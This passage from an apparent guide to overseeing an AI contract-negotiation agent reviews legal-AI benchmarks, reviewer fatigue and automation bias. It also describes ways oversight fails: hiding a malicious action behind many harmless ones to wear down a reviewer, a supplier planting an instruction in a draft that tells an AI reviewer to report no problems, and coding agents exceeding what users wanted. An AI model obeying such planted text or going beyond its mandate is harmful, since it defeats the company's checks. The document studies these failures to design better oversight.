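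Finding a clause and judging its risk are different skills, and a February 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, measured something close to each. The best tools scored slightly higher than a group of lawyers at extracting terms from documents. But when one contract contained three warranty disclaimers, every tool found at least one and none found all three. The lawyers did much better than the tools at redlining, which means marking up a contract with proposed changes. In one example, the lawyers easily found the single new paragraph in a licence agreement. One tool couldn't tell the new text from the old, and the other also reported changes that nobody had made.

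Two other tests found similar gaps. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 types of clause and counted how often they wrongly answered that the contract had no such clause. The models did worse on rare or long clauses. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), models struggled to detect and explain contradictions and omissions that researchers had planted in contracts.

Models have improved since then, but they still struggle to judge risk. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave models a single clause from a Japanese contract and asked for the risks to the client, points to negotiate and a revised clause. Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points on a checklist drawn from official commentary, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. The open model that drafted whole contracts best scored 83% on drafting and 24% on review. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the scoring methods differ, but a tool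 that drafts well may still miss most of the risks in someone else's clause.

RedlineBench, a 2026 test by the law firm Crosby and the AI-data company micro1, simulated negotiations over software contracts and scored models against criteria written by lawyers. The models passed 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting it. They also scored lowest on the opening markup, where the lawyers agreed most about which issues mattered. A manufacturer that lets such a model answer its suppliers' edits would concede too much. Crosby and micro1 both have a commercial interest in the subject. Artificial Lawyer, a news site, describes Crosby as an "AI native" law firm.

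A model can get nearly every detail right and still fail to finish a job without an error. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a ranking of AI agents on 120 legal tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria overall, but it met every criterion in only 27.1% of the tasks. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would complete about 27% of tasks with 35 criteria each, since 0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27. The legal-software company Harvey built the test, which covers many kinds of legal work. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, announced 500 more tasks that are closer to what the manufacturer's reviewers do.

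Lawyers make many mistakes too. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a study in which lawyers produced a reliable draft in just over half of the contract-drafting tasks. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that some legal AI tools in that study raised material risks that the lawyers had missed.

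Ivo's study is the closest to the manufacturer's playbook review. Ivo's product, Claude for Word and one experienced lawyer each marked up 19 real contracts, and three lawyers scored the anonymous markups. Ivo's product and the experienced lawyer scored almost the same, but both averaged below five out of ten. Ivo (2026) explains in its press release that the playbook was part of its product's configuration, while Claude received it in a prompt.

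| Study | Task | AI | Lawyers | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, 2025 | Extraction: 30 questions on 29 documents | Best tool 75.1% | 71.1% | Vals AI, which had one or more tested vendors as customers and let vendors withdraw |
| Vals AI, 2025 | Redlining: 20 questions | Best tool 65.0% or 59.4% (the study gives both) | 79.7% | As above |
| LawSites, 2025 | Drafting: 30 tasks, 13 tools | Best tool 73.3% reliable | Average 56.7%, best 70% | Legalbenchmarking.ai |
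| Ivo, 2026 | Redlining: 19 contracts | Ivo 4.52 out of 10, in under 3 minutes each; Claude 3.50, in about 5 | 4.56 out of 10, in about 32 minutes each | Ivo, which sells one of the tools |
| micro1, 2026 | Negotiation: 3 scenarios of 4 turns | Best model 50.5% | Wrote the criteria | Crosby and micro1 |
| Vals AI, 2026 | 120 legal tasks | Best model completed 27.1% | No comparison | Vals AI, using Harvey's test |

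*Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (LawGeex, 2018) announced that software was 94% accurate and lawyers 85% in a test run by LawGeex, a vendor. The test used non-disclosure agreements and 2018 software, so it provides little evidence about supply contracts or current models.

For the manufacturer, these results favour using software to build the comparison table and a lawyer to judge the risks. The lawyer should read the clauses on liability, indemnity, exclusivity and data herself even if the tool reports no departure.

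### The legal reading

The legal reviewer has the full draft and the comparison table. For each important promise, she asks whether it is clear, whether a court would enforce it, and whether the company could tolerate the result.

The exclusivity clause covers "all packaging requirements". The agent was negotiating about boxes, but the manufacturer also buys plastic film and pallets, so the clause may promise far more business than anyone intended. The forecast clause is also unclear because, as Solicitors Journal points out, a right to use data to "improve" a service once suggested fault-finding and usage statistics, but may now include training AI models. Deleting the manufacturer's forecasts after a model has been trained on them does not necessarily remove what the model learned.

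Smooth wording can make legal errors hard to notice. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examines AI-written clauses that read well but fail legally, such as a privacy clause that confuses the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data with those of the company that handles the data for it.

The reviewer checks whether the contract's terms are enforceable. A promise by the supplier to "aim to deliver within five days" gives the manufacturer very little to sue on. The portal terms could also defeat a good clause if they let the supplier change the deal by updating a web page, so the reviewer adds a sentence stating that the signed contract prevails over any online terms.

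To judge whether the damages cap is acceptable, she needs to find out from the factory how much a late delivery would cost, because the contract doesn't show this. Suppose a late delivery stops the packing line for one shift and costs $15,000. With a yearly cap of $10,500, the manufacturer would bear $4,500 of the first stoppage and the full cost of a second in the same year, in return for a discount worth $2,000 a year.

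A legal review often fails because the reviewer reads clauses one at a time. Here the exclusivity clause stops the manufacturer from buying boxes elsewhere, and the draft has no remedy for late delivery. Together they could leave the factory waiting for boxes.

### The compliance checks

To decide whether the deal is allowed, the compliance reviewer needs the supplier's ownership details and the negotiation record as well as the contract.

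| Area | Question | Box deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Is the supplier or an owner on a sanctions list? | The January sale means checking the new owners |
| Competition law | Does the deal shut out rivals or pass information to a competitor? | The supplier also serves a competitor, which might learn from the forecasts |
| Bribery | Has anyone offered an employee a benefit? | The supplier offered the packaging buyer two cup-final tickets |
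| Privacy | Will the supplier handle personal data? | The portal stores the names and phone numbers of warehouse staff |
| Employment | Will the supplier's workers be on site? | No |
| Sector rules | Do special product rules apply? | No food touches the boxes, so food-contact rules do not apply |

Searching only for the supplier's name would miss a sanctioned owner. Under American rules, a company counts as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own at least half of it, even if the company isn't on any sanctions list. The exclusivity is less worrying because, in the EU, a general exemption covers most exclusive purchasing for up to five years if neither company has more than 30% of its market.

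A clause can pass the legal test but fail the compliance test. Suppose the supplier offers to send spare parts directly to the manufacturer's customers in California and needs their names and addresses. The legal reviewer accepts the clause because it is clear, enforceable and cheap. But California's privacy law may require specific written promises from the supplier, such as not selling the data, and Ivo's sample playbook requires these promises whenever that law applies. If they are missing, the compliance reviewer rejects the clause. Conversely, the $10,500 damages cap breaks no compliance rule but fails the legal test because it is a bad risk.

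This difference affects who can overrule a reviewer. The head of purchasing could accept a low cap in return for a larger discount, but could not let the manufacturer break sanctions law for any discount.

Compliance checks fail when the company relies on results from when the supplier first signed up. They also fail when each reviewer assumes the other has read the negotiation record, the only place the football tickets appear.

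### The four possible decisions

The reviewers now have to approve the deal, amend it, refuse it or send it up to someone with more authority.

Approval covers only the exact wording reviewed, so if the supplier changes the text afterwards, the software should return the draft to the reviewer. To amend a deal, the reviewer supplies new wording and states how far the agent may move from it. A refusal ends the negotiation and withdraws any open offer. The reviewer must give a reason for it, so that the buyer doesn't submit the same deal again through another route. A reviewer who refers a deal to someone more senior should send a recommendation with the file.

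For the box deal, the packaging buyer suggests promising this supplier 20,000 boxes at $1.05 and buying the other 20,000 from the rival at $0.95. That would cost $40,000 a year, compared with $42,000 under the exclusive deal, and would leave the manufacturer free to switch. The reviewers choose to amend the deal. They would have referred it to the head of purchasing if the buyer had insisted on exclusivity, and refused it if a new owner had been under sanctions.

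The legal reviewer asks for a damages cap of $44,000, the same as in the current contract, because a late delivery would stop the same packing line whatever the order is worth. The playbook would allow a cap of $21,000 for the smaller order.

The decision step often goes wrong when a reviewer approves a draft "subject to comments". The agent or the buyer sees an approval, the comments stay in an email, and the supplier signs the old draft. If the other side still has to accept a condition, the decision is an amendment rather than an approval.

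### A model decision record

The reviewers complete the record before the agent sends the reply:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deal | Cardboard boxes, supplier's draft 3, received 3 March |
| Reason for escalation | Exclusivity clause; software held the draft |
| Material read | Full draft, portal terms of 1 February, negotiation record, agent's mandate, three quotes |
| Errors in the agent's summary | The price was not the lowest of three quotes: the third is $0.95. Other terms were not standard. |
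| Legal findings | Exclusivity covers all packaging. The damages cap is below the cost of one stoppage. No remedy for late delivery. Forecast use is unclear. |
| Compliance findings | New owners cleared on 5 March. Buyer declined the tickets. Forecasts must not reach other customers. |
| Decision | Amend |
| Required changes | 20,000 boxes at $1.05 over 12 months; no exclusivity; $44,000 damages cap; refund and right to buy elsewhere if late; forecasts only to fill our orders, with no AI training; signed contract prevails over portal terms |
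| Permitted fallback | Damages cap of $30,000, enough for two stoppages |
| Not checked | Supplier's finances |
| Decided by | Legal reviewer and compliance reviewer, by name, 5 March |
| Valid for | These changes only, until 31 March |

The "not checked" line stops later readers from assuming the review covered everything. The line on errors in the agent's summary shows whether the agent keeps making the same mistake, which helps anyone who later audits its deals. The company loses both benefits if the agent writes the record from its own summary.

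### When the supplier also uses AI

People who negotiate with counterparties using AI often complain about long replies. A supplier's AI agent might respond in eleven minutes with nine pages, where a lawyer would have taken a day and changed six lines. National Law Review's *Tips For Working with Counterparties using AI Tools in Contract Negotiations* (2026) suggests that AI may slow deals down as often as it speeds them up, because it produces so much text.

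In RedlineBench, the models made fewer edits to each contract than the lawyers did, but their average edit was 318 to 518 characters long, compared with 101 for the lawyers. Multiplying the number of edits by their average length shows that the models' markups contained roughly 1.7 to 4.6 times as much edited text. The models also tended to replace large blocks of a paragraph where a lawyer would change a few words. A reviewer then has to reread the whole paragraph, since it may contain a small change to a liability cap.

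The other side's agent can produce another draft for very little, but each reading costs the manufacturer $90. Five rounds would cost it $450, nearly a quarter of the yearly saving that prompted the negotiation.

The National Law Review piece suggests asking whether the other side is using AI, explaining the reasons for a position so that its tool can take them into account, agreeing to limit the number of exchanges, and discussing the hard points by phone. These are one lawyer's suggestions, but they take little effort to try. The manufacturer could allow two written rounds and then require a call between the packaging buyer and a person at the supplier. The buyer should send a short written note afterwards to keep the negotiation record complete.

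The reviewer should also have software compare each new draft with the last version she read, because the supplier's tracked changes may be incomplete. If the manufacturer's agent answers the supplier's edits, it should escalate every change to a clause she has reviewed, because RedlineBench suggests that it would otherwise accept most of them.

Many rounds also leave small errors behind, such as a reference to a clause that no longer exists. *ContractScrub* tests whether models can find such errors in a final check. Only one model had an average recall above 0.60, so the others missed at least 40% of what they should have found, averaged across the categories. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the test has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, and that about half of the items only require the model to list defined terms.

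People miss these errors as well. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports an analysis by Spellbook, which sells contract-drafting software and so benefits from a high figure. Before approving the final box contract, the reviewer should run the automated check and then reread the whole text herself, including the clauses that nobody meant to change.

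## Why reviewers approve too much, and what helps

The reviewer who amended the box deal opened every document in the file. Suppose the same deal had instead reached her late on a Friday, after thirty routine reorders with nothing wrong in them. Suppose also that the agent had recommended approving all thirty-one, and she had done so.

A reviewer who approves a damages cap of $10,500 that is too low may have stopped reading closely after so many requests, or she may have trusted the agent's recommendation. She may also have relied on the agent's summaries for so long that she no longer recognizes the cap as low. Rest would cure tiredness but not misplaced trust or lost skill, so a company needs to know which problem it has.

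### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

**Approval fatigue** comes from the number of requests. It shows up over a day or a week, when the reviewer spends less time on the fortieth contract than on the fourth and raises fewer objections, even though the contracts are no easier. Deadlines and bonuses can lead to equally quick approvals from a reviewer who isn't tired.

**Automation bias** comes from seeing the recommendation, so it can affect even the first deal on a Monday morning. It shows when a reviewer reaches the right answer alone, then abandons it after seeing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted such cases among pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample and then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times (about 7% of all assessments) from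 right to wrong. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more common, but it made the errors larger.

Lawyers may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected experiments, nine of which found the bias and four of which did not. The bias was weak or absent where experts did their usual work, and the evidence for it was much stronger among online workers with no stake in the answer. A lawyer who has read supply contracts for ten years is therefore in the safer group when she reviews another supply contract, but not when she reviews a software licence under foreign law.

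**Loss of skill** develops over months or years. It shows when the reviewer works without the agent and misses something she would once have caught. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the cases the machine can't handle. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

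For contract reviewers, loss of skill is plausible but less well supported than the other two causes. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programming, essay writing and other work outside contract review. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise steps in a plan that is still running. That reply is good for programmers but weaker for lawyers, because a contract does not change while they read it.

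*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that any of these problems can exist long before anyone discovers a bad deal. A reviewer who has stopped reading still returns her decisions on time, and probably faster than before.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic switched new sessions on several paid plans to "auto mode", in which an AI model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous makes most of these decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

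A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran even if approved.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Sessions | Share |
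|---|---|---|
| Testers, in total | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier, in total | 937 | 89% |
| Classifier only | 800 | 76% |
| Tester only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Both | 137 | 13% |
| Neither | 110 | 10% |

The last two rows follow from the others. The testers would have added little as a second check, because a person and the classifier together would have caught 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

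The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands when they had just started. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. The gap is some evidence that people think harder about a whole proposal than about one step, but it isn't proof. Most single commands are harmless, so 97% could be close to the right approval rate, and a user can reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature.

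Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user didn't explicitly request. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and benefits when customers let its agents run longer. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. For a contract reviewer, the nearest equivalent of a clearly dangerous command is a price with an extra zero, which ordinary software can catch. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't use 13.6% as its reviewers' detection rate. But the decline within a session is a good reason not to give anyone fifty reorders to review in a row.

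### Reviewers at work

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people over months instead of hours. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 programmers who had repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

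Approvals of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents were updated in 2025, and their code may have improved enough to justify the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule this out. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. A company that sees its own approval rate rise can't tell which explanation applies until it checks whether the agent's deals have improved.

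For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people are more likely to understate their carelessness than to exaggerate it. Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only show that the user is tired. For the same reason, a purchasing agent shouldn't treat a series of quick approvals as broader authority to make deals.

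Most respondents (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more access. Reviewers can save attention this way only if the consequences of a request are clear, and many requests don't make them clear.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do, such as a routine-looking instruction to run a script containing harmful code. People tend to report disasters, so these counts don't measure how often approvals go wrong.

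Contract software can also request approval without describing the commitment. "Approve supplier draft 3, saving 4.5%?" leaves out almost everything the company would be agreeing to. A better request would be: "Approve buying all our packaging from this supplier for three years? If late deliveries stop our production line, we can recover at most $10,500 a year."

### Attention as a limited budget

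Several papers from 2026 treat a reviewer's attention as something that each request uses up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first and gets worse after a certain number of reviews. If C is that number and n is how many reviews she has done, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is:

**r(n) = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)** once n exceeds C, but never below 0.2.

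With C = 25, she catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan ran this reviewer on 125 deliberately difficult coding actions. When software sent her all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent her the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even counting those the software let pass without review. With C = 50, the best share to send her was 72%.

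The result follows from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. A lawyer could have a much higher C, or recover after a break. The useful conclusion is that sending a harmless deal to a reviewer leaves her less attention for the next one, even when she handles it correctly.

An attacker can also exploit this. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the software escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when it escalated 26%. A supplier could do something similar by making forty trivial edits and one change to the liability cap. This may even happen unintentionally if the supplier's AI agent rewrites whole paragraphs.

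If several agents share one reviewer, each may consider only its own deal. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem mathematically and recommends that a central system charge agents for the reviewer's attention each question uses. The agents then search harder for answers themselves when the reviewer is busy. They can also withdraw questions they no longer need answered. If the packaging agent has asked about unusual terms from three suppliers and then reaches an ordinary deal with a fourth, it should remove its questions about the other three from the reviewer's queue.

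The budget also depends on the agent a company buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 4,000 deals, that gap would mean another 384 reviews for the manufacturer, or 288 hours a year. Before buying an agent, a company should ask how much review the agent needs as well as how accurate it is.

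### The manufacturer's 1,400 hours

These are the main ways the manufacturer's two reviewers could spend their year, at 45 minutes a review unless stated:

| Plan | Deals reviewed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review every deal properly | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Review every deal in the hours available | 4,000 | 1,400, or 21 minutes each |
| Review the 15% that the agent escalates | 600 | 450 |
| Also sample 5% of the other 3,400 | 170 | 128 |

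Escalation and sampling together take 578 hours. If the 50 exclusive deals need three hours each, the total rises to about 690, which still leaves half the year's hours for second drafts, calls to suppliers and busy weeks.

Carefully reviewing only the riskiest deals can prevent as much loss as reviewing every deal for 21 minutes. Under the invented figures in the review-pays rule, the 4,000 deals carry an expected loss of $1,315,000. A careful review of the riskiest 1,000 catches 60% of their harmful terms and prevents $771,000 of that loss. To prevent as much by reading all 4,000, reviewers would have to catch 59% of the harmful terms while spending less than half as long on each deal.

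American courts show what can happen when reviewers have too little time. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen requirements in each debt case. An audit of 188 court-approved cases found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% should have led to a smaller award. The researchers' assistants needed about 14 minutes a case. The audit can't separate haste from other causes of error, but it covers real legal files and decisions.

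The riskiest 1,000 deals are 25% of the total, so the rule selects more than the 15% in the table. Reviewing the extra 400 mid-sized contracts would save the manufacturer about $36,000 after review costs, if the reviewers stay equally careful. If the larger workload lowered their detection rate by three percentage points on every deal, the gain would disappear, mostly because they would miss more problems in the exclusive deals. The manufacturer could start at 15%, measure the detection rate, and add contracts as long as the rate holds.

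A yearly total also doesn't show when contracts pile up. The reviewers have about 28 hours a week, but if 60 escalated contracts all expire on 31 March, reviewing them will take 45 hours in the same few days. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, makes a company's escalation rules depend on its staffing because the queue grows without limit when cases arrive faster than people can handle them. If nobody can answer before an action becomes hard to undo, SARC requires the software to refuse it. The manufacturer would then let a supplier's offer lapse and might lose a discount. It could avoid most of these losses by spreading renewal dates over the year.

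### Fewer and larger decisions

Reviewers can save attention by making one decision on the whole deal instead of many small approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The purchasing software could hold a complete draft, so the reviewer sees the lower price, the exclusivity and the damages cap together instead of approving each term as the agent negotiates it. The method fails once the agent has sent the offer, because the company can't undo a contract as easily as a change to a file.

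Showing reviewers fewer prompts is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those that an AI reviewer referred to them, and the third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each of four types of action.

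| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI reviewer passes on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so most decisions still came back to them later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one at a time. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Recruitment for the rules group was partly non-random, and the difference between this group and the AI-reviewer group was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

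A company that writes "ask legal" beside every unusual term in its mandate may get the same result. If the company would refuse a term in nearly every case, the agent should refuse it, and the deal owner can request an exception. The manufacturer could treat exclusivity this way and keep escalation for terms where the answer varies.

Reviewers can also become careless when they approve larger batches. A reviewer who approves thirty reorders with one click is approving documents she hasn't read. Software should first check whether each reorder uses the unchanged template and falls within the limits, then show her the few that don't.

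### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. In the box deal, the reviewer would read the clauses on exclusivity, liability and data, write "approve", "amend" or "refuse" beside each, and only then open the agent's recommendation.

Having reviewers make their own estimates before they see the AI's advice doesn't eliminate automation bias. The pathology experts did this and still made 38 harmful switches. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order with samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public. People switched to the AI's wrong answer at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These figures don't show how many more people would have followed the advice if they had seen it first.

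The written first view is still worth having because it gives the company a record of when the agent changed a reviewer's mind and whether that was an improvement. It takes time, so the manufacturer should reserve it for deals that depart from the playbook. Reviewers may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

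An easier change is to make disagreeing take no more effort than agreeing. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The manufacturer's reviewers must give a reason when they refuse a deal, so a tired reviewer can save time by approving it. Requiring a one-line reason for approving exclusive or unusual terms would remove most of that time saving.

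### Rotation and practice without AI

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving long runs of approvals a second look, but they tested neither idea. Rotation might help a reviewer who has stopped reading familiar templates closely, but it doesn't reduce the number of deals, and the new reviewer may not know that a particular supplier tends to hide charges in its delivery terms. The manufacturer has only two reviewers, so it could have them swap supplier groups every six months and consult each other.

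A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. If 2% of mid-sized contracts contain a harmful term, even a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong in 50 of them. The company should reread some of the approved contracts before it blames anyone.

To limit loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI. Each of the manufacturer's reviewers could mark up one contract a month with the software switched off and compare the result with a colleague's. At two hours a contract, this would take 48 hours a year. There is no good evidence yet on how much practice is enough.

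### AI as the first reviewer

Software can also read a deal before the reviewer does and point her to the clauses that need attention. The best legal evidence is the debt-case trial in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, in which 66 law students checked files against seven requirements. For an average requirement, students using the AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where they would otherwise have had to search many pages.

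Cutting review time by 26% on the manufacturer's 600 escalated deals would free about 117 hours. The real saving would probably be smaller, because many of those deals contain unusual clauses.

An AI first reviewer also needs fixed instructions on what to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers told about the likely error rate tended to check either everything or nothing. They caught about a third of the planted errors when they could look up only one source, and all of them with nine lookups. The manufacturer's software should therefore check every playbook rule against the draft each time, instead of leaving it to the model how much to check.

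More checking brings more false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared 45 scientists' judgments of AI and human reviews of scientific papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant problems than the best-rated human reviewer, but their accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points below that reviewer's 92.3%. If a contract tool raises twenty points on every draft, the lawyer will soon tire of the tool's warnings instead of the agent's requests, and start to dismiss the warnings unread.

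### Should AI approve routine deals?

Some companies will want to go further and let an AI reviewer give the approval. Programming is already moving that way. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes auto mode as the built-in default on every plan in later versions, and Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps.

AI approval can provide a check where there would otherwise be none. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. The manufacturer is in a similar position with most of its reorders, where a human review would save only $6 on average. An AI check with the same detection rate would be worthwhile at any cost below $6, and its detection rate would not fall over the year.

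Automated reviewers still make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to delete its history. In the same way, an AI contract reviewer could treat last year's approval of one exclusive deal as permission for another. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice when it made auto mode the default.

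Legal knowledge is another weakness. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models on Indian contract law. They did well on established principles, but their rate of confident errors reached 31.7% on recent changes in legislation. Having the AI escalate when it is unsure won't catch these errors, because the AI is confident when it makes them. The approver may also share the agent's blind spots, as the supervising agent did in Project Vend.

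The classifier's defence against manipulation is also hard to copy. Anthropic hides the coding agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't talk it into an approval, along with the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain hostile instructions. A company can hide its purchasing agent's arguments from an AI contract reviewer, but the reviewer has to read the supplier's draft, where the supplier could insert an instruction to report no problems.

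On balance, the evidence supports letting AI approve reorders that use an unchanged template and stay within fixed limits, with people reading a random sample. Ordinary software has already checked the price and quantity of those deals, so an AI mistake could do less harm. For all other deals, the AI reviewer should be able to stop a deal or send it to a person, but not waive a person's approval, so that it adds a check without removing the human one.

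### Contract decisions that the evidence does not reach

None of these experiments measured lawyers approving contracts that an AI agent had negotiated. A dangerous command can delete a database within seconds, and everyone agrees afterwards that it was a mistake. An indemnity may cost nothing for four years and then a great deal, and two good lawyers can disagree about whether it was worth accepting. That leaves the following decisions without direct evidence in favour of an AI approver:

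- accepting exclusivity, an uncapped indemnity or a lower damages cap in return for a better price
- deciding whether a new use of the company's data is acceptable
- judging whether an unfamiliar type of contract is lawful
- making an exception for an important supplier

The experiments also provide little evidence about missing terms. *What is Human in Judgment?* could measure only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when the system gave no warning. The box draft's missing remedy for late delivery is an omission of this kind.

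## How commercial pressure weakens review

A rested, experienced reviewer who distrusts the agent may still approve a bad deal if refusing it would harm her or her colleagues too much. Suppose the manufacturer pays its packaging buyer a bonus on the savings he secures by 31 March. He sends the exclusive box deal to the legal department on 9 March, one day before the offer expires, after turning away the rival supplier. His manager also writes the reviewer's yearly appraisal. The reviewer notices that the damages cap is too low but approves the deal.

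The contract won't show why she did this, but other records might. Each sign below is a reason to open the file but not proof, because it can also have an innocent cause.

| Pressure | How it works | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus with a closing date | The deal owner gives away terms to sign in time | Deals signed just before the date contain more concessions |
| Reviewer who answers to the deal owner, or whose appraisal depends on speed | Questions and refusals hurt her own prospects | She amends fewer deals for some owners, or her decisions cluster just inside the time target |
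| Exceptions that become normal | Each exception becomes an argument for the next | Managers renew the same exception repeatedly, or raise a limit after a breach |
| Split deals | Each part stays below the approval threshold | Many agreements fall just under it, some with the same supplier in the same month |
| Side letters | The reviewer never sees the promise | Refunds, credits or late payments have no basis in the contract |
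| Late requests | Refusal has become expensive by the time she reads the deal | Requests arrive a day before the offer expires, or after the first delivery |

Nobody seems to have measured these pressures in deals negotiated by AI agents. The evidence from ordinary business is older and better, though most of it concerns software sales and banking.

### Bonuses with a closing date

Companies that sell large software systems often pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their total sales for the period. In an example from *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), the rate is 5% at $500,000 in sales, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million.

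Suppose a salesperson has two deals of $550,000 each, and her commission rate applies to everything she sells in the quarter. If the deals close in different quarters, she earns 5% of each, or $55,000 in total. If she gives one customer 10% off to sign early, both deals close in the same quarter and she earns 8% of $1,045,000, or $83,600. She earns $28,600 more, while her employer gives up $55,000 in price and also pays the larger commission.

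Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured this effect at one leading vendor. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data covered almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated the extra discount that went with a personal incentive to close in that quarter. He also found that the pattern was not explained by the vendor deliberately charging different customers different prices.

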